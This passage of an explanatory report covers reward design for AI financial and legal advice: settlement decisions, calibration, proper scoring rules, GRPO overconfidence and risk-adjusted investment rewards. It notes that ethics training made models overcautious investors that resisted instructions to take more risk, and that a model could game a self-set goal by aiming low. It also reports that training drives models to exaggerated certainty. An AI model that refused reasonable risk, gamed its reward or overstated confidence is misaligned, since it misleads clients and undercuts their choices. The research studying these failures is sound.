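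Too much caution can also harm clients. If the saver keeps $100,000 in an account that pays 2% a year, she will have about $164,000 after 25 years, compared with about $339,000 at 5%. *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) reports that training language models to follow ethical values made them more cautious investors, which could lead them to invest too little. Telling them to take more risk did not easily override this caution. The models are old, but the result is a reason not to assume that the safest advice is prudent.

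The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) describes how Jake Nesler, a software engineer in Pennsylvania, taught a Claude-based agent his approach to trading and gave it a simulated account of $100,000. The agent kept choosing blue chips, the shares of large, established companies, so he repeatedly pushed it towards riskier trades. It then gained about 7% in 30 days, while the S&P 500 gained about 4.5%, but the account fell by as much as 22% along the way.

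One simulated month can't show whether the riskier trades were better, and Nesler said that anyone could make money on options through dumb luck. He also gave the agent about $30 of real money for prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The agent won about 60% of its trades on the price of Bitcoin but eventually lost all of the money. A reward based on the simulated account's 30-day excess return would have been +2.5 points, with no deduction for the 22% fall.

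## Advice to settle or go to trial

Litigants usually face the choice between a gamble and a certain sum when they receive a settlement offer. Suppose an engineer claims that her former employer owes her $1,000,000 for an invention. She has a 30% chance of winning at trial and gets nothing if she loses. The trial will cost her $100,000 either way. The employer offers $250,000.

The standard first step is to work out the expected value of the trial, which *Expected Value of a Lawsuit* defines as the average net payoff across the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

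0.3 × $1,000,000 − $100,000 = $200,000

Accepting is worth $50,000 more, so on these figures a good adviser recommends it. But if she refuses, the verdict may suggest otherwise:

| Verdict | Chance | Her net result | Compared with accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wins | 30% | +$900,000 | $650,000 better |
| She loses | 70% | −$100,000 | $350,000 worse |

In 30% of such cases, the verdict makes refusing look right by $650,000.

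### Predicting the verdict and advising the client

A verdict scores a prediction fairly directly. A trainer can check the model's stated chances against the results of many claims without knowing anything about the clients. The right recommendation also depends on the offer and the costs. On average, the engineer gains by refusing only if her chance of winning is above:

(offer + trial costs) ÷ award = $350,000 ÷ $1,000,000 = 35%

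If the employer had offered $150,000, the threshold would be 25%, and she should refuse based on the same prediction. A bad prediction can also lead to good advice. If a model gave her a 5% chance, its prediction would be badly wrong, but its advice to take the $250,000 would still be correct.

Near the threshold, a model that estimates a 40% chance of winning instead of 30% gives the opposite advice, and telling those two probabilities apart reliably takes about 170 independent rulings. The 30% may itself come from doubtful arithmetic. Suppose the engineer must prove that the invention was hers (60% likely) and that the contract covers it (50% likely). Multiplying gives 30%, which is correct only if the two findings are independent. A jury that believes her on one point may well believe her on the other, so her chance could be as high as 50%. JAMS's *Don't Apply Risk Analysis to Discounted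 Settlement Value* criticises this use of probabilities for violating basic assumptions of probability theory.

A trainer could replay old cases in which both the offer and the verdict are known, and reward each rollout with the money the client would have ended up with. The choice with the higher expected value then earns the higher average reward. But when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, only the chance of doing better counts, as with the saver's gamble. Training therefore pushes the model towards settling whenever the verdict has less than an even chance of beating the offer. If the engineer's chance of winning were 40%, refusing would be worth $300,000 on average, but GRPO would still teach the model to accept $250,000. If her chance were 60% and the offer $550,000, it would teach the model to refuse, even though going to trial would be worth only $500,000 on average.

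### What a trial is worth to a particular client

At a 40% chance, refusing to settle has the higher expected value, but settling may still be the prudent advice. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed sum that a client values as much as the gamble. TreeAge's *Utility Functions and Risk Preferences*, a manual for decision-analysis software, measures the client's risk aversion by the gap between this sum and the gamble's expected value.

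Calculating a certainty equivalent requires an assumption about how much each extra dollar matters to her. A common one is that doubling her wealth is equally valuable whatever she starts with, which means scoring the logarithm of her wealth. Suppose she has savings of $150,000. She will have $50,000 left if she loses and $1,050,000 if she wins, so the trial is worth:

50,000^0.6 × 1,050,000^0.4 − 150,000 ≈ $19,000

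The same calculation for wealthier clients, each with a 40% chance, gives very different answers:

| Savings before trial | Savings after losing | Certainty equivalent of the trial | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $50,000 | $19,000 | Accept $250,000 |
| $500,000 | $400,000 | $160,000 | Accept $250,000 |
| $2,000,000 | $1,900,000 | $250,000 | Either |
| $10,000,000 | $9,900,000 | $288,000 | Go to trial |

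The logarithm is only an assumption, and a client with a secure salary could reasonably take more risk than her savings suggest. An adviser would have to ask her. The verdict can't show how much risk suits each client, because it would be the same for all four.

### Comparing real offers with verdicts

Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008), in *Let's Not Make a Deal*, scored real settlement decisions against what happened at trial. They studied 2,054 California civil cases, reported between November 2002 and December 2005, in which negotiations had failed and a jury, judge or arbitrator had decided the outcome. A side made a "decision error" if it rejected the other side's last offer and then got a result no better than that offer.

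| | Share of cases | Average cost of the error |
|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff erred | 61.2% | $43,100 |
| The defendant erred | 24.3% | $1,140,000 |
| Neither erred | 14.5% | |

Kiser and colleagues link the difference in cost to framing. A plaintiff chooses between a certain gain and a gamble on a larger one, which tends to make people cautious, while a defendant chooses between a certain loss and a chance of paying nothing, which tempts people to gamble. *Risk Preference Asymmetries* (2009) likewise criticises economic models of settlement for overlooking evidence that the two sides probably have different attitudes to risk.

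Much of the asymmetry could also arise without any misjudgment. Suppose both sides know that a claim has a 30% chance of winning $1,000,000. The plaintiff demands $350,000, the defendant offers $250,000, and they go to trial because neither will compromise. By this measure, the plaintiff errs 70% of the time, at a cost of $250,000, and the defendant errs 30% of the time, at a cost of $650,000. A plaintiff who loses gives up only the offer, which averaged about $49,000 in the cases where plaintiffs erred, while a defendant's loss has no such limit.

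The definition also counts plaintiffs as having erred if they were offered nothing and then lost at trial, even though they had turned down no money. This is because Kiser and colleagues recorded an offer of $0 when the defendant made none, and counted a result equal to the offer as an error.

Plaintiffs did better on average than the error rates suggest. Across the three groups of cases combined, the average last offer was about $112,000, the average award was $536,000 and the average demand was $667,000. As a group, plaintiffs therefore received nearly five times what they had turned down, before paying their own lawyers. Kiser, quoted in Good Authority's *Should You Settle*, warns plaintiffs that the offer they see as half a loaf is usually a whole loaf or more. That was true in most of these cases, but very large awards in a minority of them more than offset what the other plaintiffs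 lost by refusing the offer.

The choice of reward matters a great deal in medical malpractice cases. Plaintiffs made a decision error 81% of the time, meaning they rejected an offer and got no more than that at trial, yet the average award was $235,000 and the average offer only $31,000. A model rewarded for avoiding decision errors would learn to tell clients to accept almost any offer. One rewarded for the dollars clients receive would learn to tell them to refuse, though four out of five would then get no more than the offer. Neither reward accounts for which clients could afford to lose.

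### Offers that clients accept

When a case settles, there is no verdict to compare the offer with, so a verdict can test advice to settle only if the client ignores that advice. The same is true of advice not to sue. Kiser and colleagues left out settled cases, about 29% of the roughly 4,600 in their source, and acknowledge that their error rates may not apply to those cases.

As a rough check, they looked at 369 tried cases in which one side's lawyer also worked as a mediator. Plaintiffs with such a lawyer erred in 48.5% of cases, compared with 61.2% in the main sample. The lower rate suggests that skill in settling helps, but those cases came from a much longer period, 1985 to 2006, and, like the main sample, they exclude every offer that a client accepted.

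The trainer's replayed cases have the same gap. The reward for "accept" is known whenever there was an offer, but the reward for "refuse" only if both sides refused. The model would learn mostly from offers that one side thought too low or demands that the other thought too high, but it would advise clients whose offers may be reasonable.

### Learning from lawyers' assessments

A trainer could instead use lawyers' own estimates, which also exist for settled cases. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) tested the accuracy of such estimates by asking US lawyers with a case due for trial within 6 to 12 months to name the minimum result they would count as a win and estimate their chance of achieving it. The 481 lawyers in the final sample gave themselves a 64% chance on average and met their goal in 57% of cases.

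| Lawyer's side | Average stated chance | Goal met | Lawyer later claimed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiff | 65% | 52% | 60% |
| Civil defendant | 65% | 63% | 70% |
| Criminal prosecution | 73% | 67% | 77% |
| Criminal defence | 50% | 44% | 60% |

The most confident lawyers were the furthest off. Those who put their chance of meeting their goals between 86% and 100% met them only 70% of the time, according to UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. Lawyers who put their chance at 45% or less were too pessimistic, expecting to succeed 27% of the time on average but succeeding 48% of the time. Neither more years in practice nor being asked to list reasons they might fail improved lawyers' estimates.

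A model trained to imitate these estimates would make the same errors. Civil lawyers who put their chances above 75% estimated 81% on average but succeeded in 63% of cases. If the model overstated the engineer's chance of winning by as much, it would value her trial at $707,000 when it was worth $526,000, and would advise her to turn down an offer of $600,000.

Asking lawyers afterwards whether they had succeeded would hide the problem. About 66% said they had met their goal, but only 57% had. Compared with these reports, their original estimates look slightly too low. Their satisfaction is no better as a label, because two-thirds of the lawyers who missed their goal were pleased with the result.

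Compared with matching offers against verdicts, the study's method has the clear advantage that it can score cases that settle. About 59% of the cases did, and Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues could score them because each lawyer had named a goal in advance. A trainer could likewise have a model name a minimum acceptable result and then check it against the case's outcome. The trainer would need to control how the goals are set, though, since a model could score well by aiming low, for example by naming a goal of $50,000 for a claim worth $300,000.

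### Learning from verdicts

Training on verdicts avoids copying lawyers' optimism but introduces other errors. As Priest and Klein argued, the disputes that reach trial are not typical of disputes in general. In Kiser and colleagues' sample, error rates also varied by tribunal. Plaintiffs erred in 64% of jury trials and 29% of arbitrations, and defendants in 22% of jury trials and 45% of arbitrations. The jury and arbitration cases may differ in other ways, but a model trained on jury verdicts could still mislead a client whose contract requires arbitration.

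Verdicts also don't show how much a case should have settled for. Even if Lera and colleagues' program forecast that the engineer's case would probably settle, she still wouldn't know from that whether to hold out for more than $250,000. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues call verdicts "very blunt instruments" for improving lawyers' calibration, because they depend on so much outside the lawyer's control and reveal little more than who won.

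### What no ruling scores

Some of a client's gains and losses never appear in a ruling. The JAMS article lists the strain of long uncertainty and damage to reputation or relationships among the things settlement formulas leave out.

The financial cost of waiting is the easiest to add. If the engineer waits the federal median of 33.7 months for a trial and could earn 5% a year on her money, an award of $1,000,000 is worth about $872,000 today. With a 40% chance of winning, the trial is then worth about $249,000 after subtracting the $100,000 in costs without discounting them, slightly less than the offer. This figure doesn't account for nearly three years of worrying about the trial.

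Privacy usually favours settling. The parties can agree to keep a settlement confidential, whereas a trial may expose the engineer's emails and work history to her next employer. Precedent can favour either choice. If 40 of her colleagues signed the same contract, the employer may pay far more than her claim is worth to avoid a ruling that helps all of them, so a good adviser would tell her to ask for more. But if she wants to establish a rule for those colleagues, a private settlement of any size won't achieve that.

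She may also want a judge to hear what happened and say publicly that the invention was hers. At a 30% chance of winning, accepting the settlement leaves her only $50,000 better off on average. If being heard is worth more than that to her, and she can afford to lose, she has good reason to refuse. A reward based on money would penalize advice to refuse in the 70% of cases where she loses.

It is unclear how often such wishes decide a case. Kiser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only three of 735 California lawyers mentioned a desire for vindication when asked why their cases had gone to trial, though their clients might have answered differently. The mediator Jeff Trueman reports that a number of lawyers whose decisions were "bad" by Kiser's measure would try the same cases again, because they define success in other ways. According to an article in Dispute Resolution Magazine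 (2015), lawyers and clients give too much weight to anything expressed as a number. Kiser and colleagues excluded from their own sample every case in which the offer included something other than money, such as $10,000 plus the return of a car.

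## Rewarding honest probabilities

The engineer's best response to a settlement offer can depend on whether her chance of winning is 30% or 40%. The simplest outcome reward gives a model no incentive to state that chance accurately.

Suppose the builder's claim has a 55% chance of success, and a model earns 1 for correctly predicting the winner and 0 otherwise. Predicting a win earns 0.55 on average, whether the model tells him the case is close or that he is certain to win. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that such rewards treat confident errors and cautious guesses alike, so training can worsen calibration even as accuracy improves.

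Rewarding the model with the probability it gave to the actual outcome is even worse. An honest forecast of 55% would average a reward of 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505, while claiming certainty in the likelier outcome would average 0.55.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Under a proper scoring rule, the honest forecast has the best expected score. The two most common rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. Let r be the stated probability that the builder wins, and let y be 1 if he wins and 0 if he loses:

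Brier penalty = (r − y)²

logarithmic penalty = −ln(probability given to what happened)

The reward is the penalty with a minus sign. If the builder's true chance is p, the expected Brier penalty is:

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p

= (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecast doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when r = p, so the honest forecast is best. For the logarithmic score, the derivative of the expected penalty is (1 − p)/(1 − r) − p/r, which is also zero only when r = p.

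Here are the expected penalties when the true chance is 70%:

| Stated chance | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 100% | 0.30 | Infinite |

When a case has a 70% chance of winning, forecasting a certain win instead of 70% raises the expected Brier penalty from 0.21 to 0.30. The logarithmic score punishes overconfidence much more heavily. If a case is lost after a forecast of 100%, the penalty is infinite, so trainers usually cap it.

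A forecaster can be well calibrated and still not know much. If petitioners win 67% of Supreme Court cases, a model that always predicts 67% is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier penalty of 0.22. If it could correctly identify half the petitioners as having a 90% chance and the other half 44%, its penalty would fall to 0.17. The Brier score therefore rewards learning about the case as well as honesty.

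Both rules penalize small errors only slightly. Saying 75% when the true probability is 70% worsens the score by 0.0025 on average, and it scores better than the honest forecast whenever the builder wins. It takes about 1,300 independent cases to distinguish the difference from luck. The proof also assumes that the forecaster cares only about getting a good score, which isn't true in a contest for first place.

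### How GRPO turns 70% into 99%

Training can spoil a proper scoring rule. Suppose the builder's true chance is 70%, and that four of eight rollouts say 70% while the other four say 90%. The trainer uses the Brier score. This is what the "90%" rollouts receive:

| | Builder wins (70%) | Builder loses (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus the group's mean | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| The same, divided by the group's standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

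GRPO's division makes the frequent small gains and the occasional large penalty the same size, so training favours exaggeration. Without the division, the penalty outweighs the gains, and training favours the honest forecast.

Bereket and Leskovec showed that the problem reinforces itself. If most forecasts are above 50%, the group's scores are more spread out when the builder loses than when he wins. The division therefore shrinks the penalty for the unlikely outcome more than the reward for the likely one. Training then makes the forecasts more extreme, which increases the imbalance.

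*AlphaBet* gives a formula for the probability that GRPO's updates aim at instead of the true one. It divides each outcome's true probability by the spread of scores under that outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For a yes-or-no question with a large group of closely clustered forecasts, the formula simplifies to the same rule for both scores:

target odds = true odds × odds of the current forecast

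A 70% chance has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. A model that already forecasts 70% is therefore pulled towards odds of 5.44, or 84%. Once its forecast reaches 84%, the target becomes 93%, and then 97%. The pull disappears only if the true chance is exactly 50%. *AlphaBet* notes that with three or more outcomes, such as a win, a loss and a settlement, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another.

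Bereket and Leskovec ran two experiments, both with the logarithmic score. In the first, they invented 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own true rate of "yes". The model was only a table that learned which probability, from 1% to 99%, to state for each category. In the second, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on real experiments in which biologists had turned down the activity of one gene at a time. The model had to state the probability that turning down a given gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity in the cell.

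Calibration error was measured by sorting the forecasts into ten bands and averaging the gap between the stated probability and how often the predicted outcome occurred in each band.

| Training method | Invented questions: calibration error | Invented questions: accuracy | Gene experiments: calibration error | Gene experiments: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
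| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

On the invented questions, the model trained with standard GRPO ended up forecasting 99% for every category with a true rate above 50% and 1% for every category below it. Accuracy barely changed because a forecast of 99% predicts the same outcome as a forecast of 70%. The figure of 0.292 is probably higher than a careful trainer would get, since the model's scores on validation questions started to fall early in the run and Bereket and Leskovec kept training to see where the forecasts would settle.

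A developer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem, but it would make the model's advice to the engineer badly wrong. If her true chance of winning were 40% and the model estimated 1%, it would value her trial at −$90,000 and advise her to accept any offer. If her chance were 60% and it estimated 99%, it would advise her to turn down $800,000 for a trial worth $500,000.

The same effect appears in forecasts of real events. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model trained with standard GRPO wrote that the chance was "extremely low, almost zero"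 and answered exactly 0.

### Rewarding win rates instead of single results

Removing the division doesn't remove the luck in each outcome. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a small model to state a team's chance of winning at a given moment in an American football game. Scoring its forecasts against the game's final result failed because a single result was too noisy a target and the updates corrupted the model's written reasoning.

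Singh and colleagues therefore replaced the result with a win rate from similar past situations. Suppose 1,000 past teams had the ball and a three-point lead with five minutes left, and 720 of them won. The penalty is then (r − 0.72)², so 72% is the best answer whoever wins this game. They also avoided applying the updates to the reasoning, either by having the model answer immediately or by updating only on the final probability. When it answered immediately, the model was as well calibrated as the betting market.

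That is a good result for a small model, but a simple statistical table achieved the same Brier score. So did a frontier model with no special training, although the frontier model's calibration was worse. Single results work better as rewards in some other settings. One likely reason they failed here is that all the plays in a game share one final result, as do all the filings in a lawsuit.

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) isolated the effect of luck with school arithmetic problems whose answers fell between 25 and 75. One model received more reward the closer it came to the correct answer. For a second model, Levy treated each correct answer as a percentage chance and replaced it with a random draw of 0 or 100, so an answer of 70 became 100 in 70% of cases. A third model received rewards only for correct formatting.

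The first model got about 75% of the problems right, the second 65% and the third 67.5%, so random outcomes were slightly worse than no information about the answer. But Levy used standard GRPO, and he says in a later note that this weakens his results on outcome rewards. GRPO's division by the standard deviation could explain much of the damage.

Levy also tried rewarding forecasts for matching the current price on Polymarket, where a price of 70 cents implies a 70% chance. After this training, a very small model came closer to the market's prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older and much larger model. But matching the market is not quite the same as being accurate. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) found systematic gaps between prices and actual probabilities in 23 million sports trades on another exchange, Kalshi.

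### Where comparable situations exist

Football has fixed rules and thousands of similar moments. Some financial questions also have many similar past cases. A trainer can count how often shares of a given volatility fell by at least 20% within a year, although many of those falls will have come from the same few crashes. A reliable rate for how often a certain kind of share will beat the index is much harder to find, because traders who notice that kind of share doing well tend to buy it until the advantage disappears.

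In law, routine claims are the best candidates, but it is hard to decide which earlier cases are similar. Suppose 5,000 builders have sued for unpaid work and 58% of them won. Only 40 of the 5,000 had a signed contract and dated photographs, and 30 of those won. That 75% rate fits a builder with the same evidence better, but with so few cases its standard error is about 7 percentage points. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that this noise remains when a trainer groups situations by similarity. The engineer's dispute over an unusual contract may have no close matches.

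Using the broad rate can also teach the model to ignore important evidence. Suppose the homeowner admitted in an email that the work was finished, which raises this builder's chance to 90%. If the trainer's target is 58%, a forecast of 90% receives a penalty of 0.10 and a forecast of 58% receives none. If the trainer used actual rulings instead, the expected penalty would be 0.09 for the 90% forecast and 0.19 for the 58% forecast. Win rates reduce the effect of luck, but the model can't learn from them about anything the trainer left out when grouping the cases. They also exclude disputes that settled, which distorts them.

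### Forecasters trained on real events

Several projects have trained good forecasters on single outcomes by using a proper score, leaving out the division and covering many different events.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and another 100,000 that a program had generated from sources such as news articles. The reward was the negative Brier score. The model saw each question once, in date order, with news headlines from before the forecast. Repeating questions led to severe overfitting because the model in effect learned the outcomes.

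The test covered two versions on 1,265 later questions. One used GRPO without dividing by the spread of the rewards. The other used ReMax, which subtracts a baseline from each reward and also omits that division. This second version combined seven forecasts per question.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
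| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Both trained versions had better (lower) Brier scores than o1, a much larger model that was among the best at the time, though only the ReMax version's lead was statistically significant. Neither came close to the market price's score. Removing the division also made some answers mix Chinese with English or turn into gibberish. The Brier score depends only on the final probability, so Turtel and colleagues added separate penalties for nonsense and missing explanations.

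Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, trained a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event happen before this date?" Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes the design. Other AI agents first research each question and write a summary. The model then describes several scenarios for when the event might happen and gives each a weight, and a program combines them into one probability. Mantic used the Brier score without GRPO's division and found training more stable than with the logarithmic score. This may be because the Brier penalty can't exceed 1, so a single surprising outcome has less influence.

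The test used questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. The test's logarithmic scale gives 0 for always saying 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the comparison. This is like raising the probability it gave to the actual outcome from 65% to 69%. Without the research summaries and scenario tools, training added only 3 points instead of 7.

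One weakness of the test is that the tournament took place in the second quarter of 2025, but the training questions run until December of that year. The model could therefore have learned about later events related to the test questions, even though it never saw the questions themselves.

Training with a proper score seems to matter more than which proper score is used. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b five times on the same 7,076 questions, each time with a different proper score. All five versions had a better Brier score than the untrained model on 965 new questions. The logarithmic score gave the lowest calibration error, 0.043, compared with 0.057 for the Brier score and 0.110 before training. Most of the comparison used only one training run per score, and the small differences in overall performance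 between the Brier and logarithmic versions varied from run to run.

A model can outscore other models and still forecast poorly. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to search for its own evidence. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and its Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.250 on the same questions. The questions were hard, chosen because the market price did not clearly favor either outcome, but that price still scored 0.189. By contrast, a tutorial model in Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* improved its Brier score from 0.200 to 0.171 on its validation questions, where always giving the average rate of "yes" from the training data would have scored 0.229.

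### From a probability to advice

The Brier score is closely related to the cost of bad settlement decisions. The engineer gains on average by refusing an offer if her chance of winning is above a threshold, which was 35% for the $250,000 offer.

Suppose the client follows a forecast r, and the offer is equally likely to put the threshold anywhere between 0 and 100%. As a share of the award, her average loss from choosing wrongly is (1 − r)²/2 if she would have won and r²/2 if she would have lost, which is half the Brier penalty. A trainer who knew what offers clients usually receive could give more weight to the thresholds that matter most to them. One of the five scores that Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues tested puts most of its weight near 50%, but had the highest calibration error of the five, at 0.095.

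This calculation treats every dollar as equally valuable to every client. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast can't show whether the engineer should take the risk, because that also depends on her savings.

Investment has the same gap between a forecast and a decision. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Forecasting* that trading requires more than forecasting. In a simulation by Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, their ReMax forecaster made a profit of $52 on $433 of bets against Polymarket prices, although those prices were more accurate overall. Nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents, where the forecasts seem to have reflected information that the prices didn't. Turtel and colleagues caution that this result doesn't predict profits in financial markets.

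One way to turn a forecast into a bet is the Kelly criterion, which *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) includes among its betting strategies. It chooses the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over many bets:

share of wealth to bet = (forecast − price) ÷ (1 − price)

If a model assigns an event a 70% chance and the bet costs 60 cents, the formula gives a stake of 25% of the client's wealth. Even if the 70% is perfectly calibrated, the 60-year-old saver would have a 30% chance of losing a quarter of her savings on one event.

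## Risk-adjusted rewards for investment advice

A well-calibrated forecast can still lead to an investment that is too large for the client. A reward function for investment advice therefore has to penalize risk as well as reward return.

### What a wider spread costs the client

Suppose the 60-year-old saver can choose between a certain gain of 5% and a fund with an even chance of gaining 25% or losing 15%. Both return 5% on average, but most people would prefer the certain gain, because an extra dollar matters more to someone who has just lost money than to someone who has just made some. Economists describe this with a utility function, u, which gives the value she puts on each level of wealth and flattens as her wealth rises.

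If she has wealth W and earns a return r, her utility is approximately:

u(W) + u′ × W × r + ½ × u″ × W² × r²

Here u′ is the slope of the curve at W, and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes, which is negative because the curve flattens. When the average return is small, the average of r² is close to the variance (the squared standard deviation). Averaging over the possible returns, dropping the constant and dividing by u′ × W gives the mean-variance reward:

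reward = average return − (A/2) × variance, where A = −W × u″/u′

A is the client's relative risk aversion. The fund has a standard deviation of 20%, so its variance is 0.04. If A is 1, the fund is worth as much to her as a guaranteed return of 3%. If A is 3, it is worth as much as a guaranteed return of about −1%, so she would do better to hold cash that earns no interest.

The choice of A can decide which investment training favours. The figures below are the rewards, in percent, for three invented investments:

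| A | Cash: certain 2% | Index fund: average 7%, standard deviation 16% | Single share: average 10%, standard deviation 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 7.0 | **10.0** |
| 1 | 2.0 | **5.7** | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | **3.2** | −14.0 |
| 5 | **2.0** | 0.6 | −30.0 |

An adviser could estimate A by asking the saver what guaranteed return she would accept in place of the even chance of +25% or −15%. If she says 2%, she is giving up 3 points of the 5% expected return to avoid the risk, so A is 1.5. Published estimates vary widely. *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* (Rácz, 2019) cites a usual range of 0.2 to 10, and *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* (Maillard, 2017) reports that the fund-rating firm Morningstar uses 3.

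A single return has no variance, so a trainer who scores one pick at a time can use r − (A/2) × (r − m)², where m is the average return for this kind of advice. Over many picks, the score averages to the mean-variance reward. But the formula penalizes very large gains. If A is 3 and m is 5%, an 80% gain scores below zero.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also cancel a penalty for risk. If one rollout recommends a gamble and the rest recommend the same certain return, the gamble's advantage depends only on whether it returned more or less than the others. Replacing each return with its utility doesn't change which return is higher, so it doesn't change the advantage. The penalty works only if the trainer drops the division.

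### A Sharpe ratio for every step

The Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation, describes a whole record, so a trainer can't calculate it for one decision. Moody and Saffell, in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, solved this with the differential Sharpe ratio, which measures how much the latest return raises or lowers the ratio. The program keeps a running average of returns, M, and a running average of squared returns, Q. After each return R, it updates them:

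new M = M + η × (R − M)

new Q = Q + η × (R² − Q)

The setting η is the weight on the latest return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026) uses 1/252, so that the averages cover roughly one year of trading days. The reward uses the old values of M and Q:

D = [Q × (R − M) − ½ × M × (R² − Q)] ÷ (Q − M²)^(3/2)

Suppose a portfolio has averaged 1% a month with a standard deviation of 4%, and ignore the risk-free rate. In percentage points, M is 1 and Q is 1² + 4² = 17, so the monthly ratio is 0.25. With η at 0.1, the next three months might look like this:

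| Month | Return | Reward D | Running ratio afterwards | Implied risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | +5% | +1.00 | 0.35 | 5.9 |
| February | −7% | −2.72 | 0.12 | 7.9 |
| March | +0.5% | +0.05 | 0.13 | 2.7 |

March's return is slightly below the running average of 0.56%, but it still earns a small reward because it makes the record steadier.

The last column comes from rearranging the formula. For a given record, D depends on the new return only through R − ½ × (M/Q) × R². M/Q therefore replaces A in the mean-variance reward, but it is set by the portfolio's past returns instead of by the client. One bad month cut it from 7.9 to 2.7, although the saver was no more willing to take risks. If the running average turns negative, so does M/Q, and the reward then favours a wider spread of returns.

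The same formula limits the reward for a good month. Borrageiro, Firoozye and Barucca (2021) point out that the Sharpe ratio penalizes returns above a threshold equal to the average squared return divided by the average return, which is 17% at the start of this example. A gain of 34% would earn the same reward as no gain. They instead use a quadratic utility, which subtracts a penalty for variance.

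Moody and Saffell trained small linear networks on the differential Sharpe ratio to switch between the S&P 500 and Treasury bills, or to bet against the index. They retrained the networks every year on the previous 20 years of data and tested them from 1970 to 1994. After trading costs of 0.5%, the annual Sharpe ratio was 0.83, compared with 0.34 for buying and holding the index. The 25-year test is long for this field, but the paper reports no version trained on profit alone, so it doesn't show how much the risk adjustment contributed.

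*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a method for training agents on the exact Sharpe ratio instead of the differential Sharpe ratio. In the training years, these agents clearly beat those trained on the differential version, but according to the paper, consistent gains are likely only if someone solves overfitting.

### Charging only for losses

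*Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) describes a hypothetical analyst who always knew which firms in each industry would do best. From 1981 to 1999, betting on the better half and against the worse half would have returned an average of 64% a year and never less than 46%. Yet the Sharpe ratio would have been only 4.26, because unusually good years increase the standard deviation. If the analyst could have reduced every year's return to that of the worst year, the ratio would have been infinite, because the standard deviation would have been zero.

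The Sortino ratio avoids this by dividing the average return by the downside deviation:

downside deviation = √(average of squared losses, counting each gain as zero)

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment*, Liu and Yang (2025) turn a ratio based on downside deviation into a reward for each step, much as Moody and Saffell did with the Sharpe ratio. The downside ratio does not depend on the order of the returns, so five losses in a row count the same as five losses spread over ten years, although consecutive losses are more likely to make a client sell in a panic. Downside deviation is also zero for a fund that has not yet lost money, however risky its holdings are.

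A drawdown penalty depends on the order of returns. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) starts with the differential Sharpe ratio and subtracts a multiple of the squared increase in drawdown at each step. Squaring penalizes sudden falls more than gradual ones. If the drawdown deepens by 10 points in one day, the penalty is 100 units, but if it deepens by 2 points a day for five days, the total is only 20. The penalty stops when the drawdown stops deepening, so a portfolio that stays 30% below its peak for five years incurs no further penalty, even if the saver planned to retire in the second year.

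### Log wealth and the Kelly stake

Liu and Yang also use the logarithm of wealth as a reward. Because log returns sum across steps, each step's reward is exactly what that step contributes to the logarithm of final wealth. For small risks, the log reward behaves like the mean-variance reward with A equal to 1.

The Kelly criterion follows from maximizing this reward. Suppose the saver stakes a share f of her wealth on a bet that she wins with probability p. She gains b dollars per dollar staked if she wins and loses the stake if she doesn't. Her average log growth is:

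p × ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

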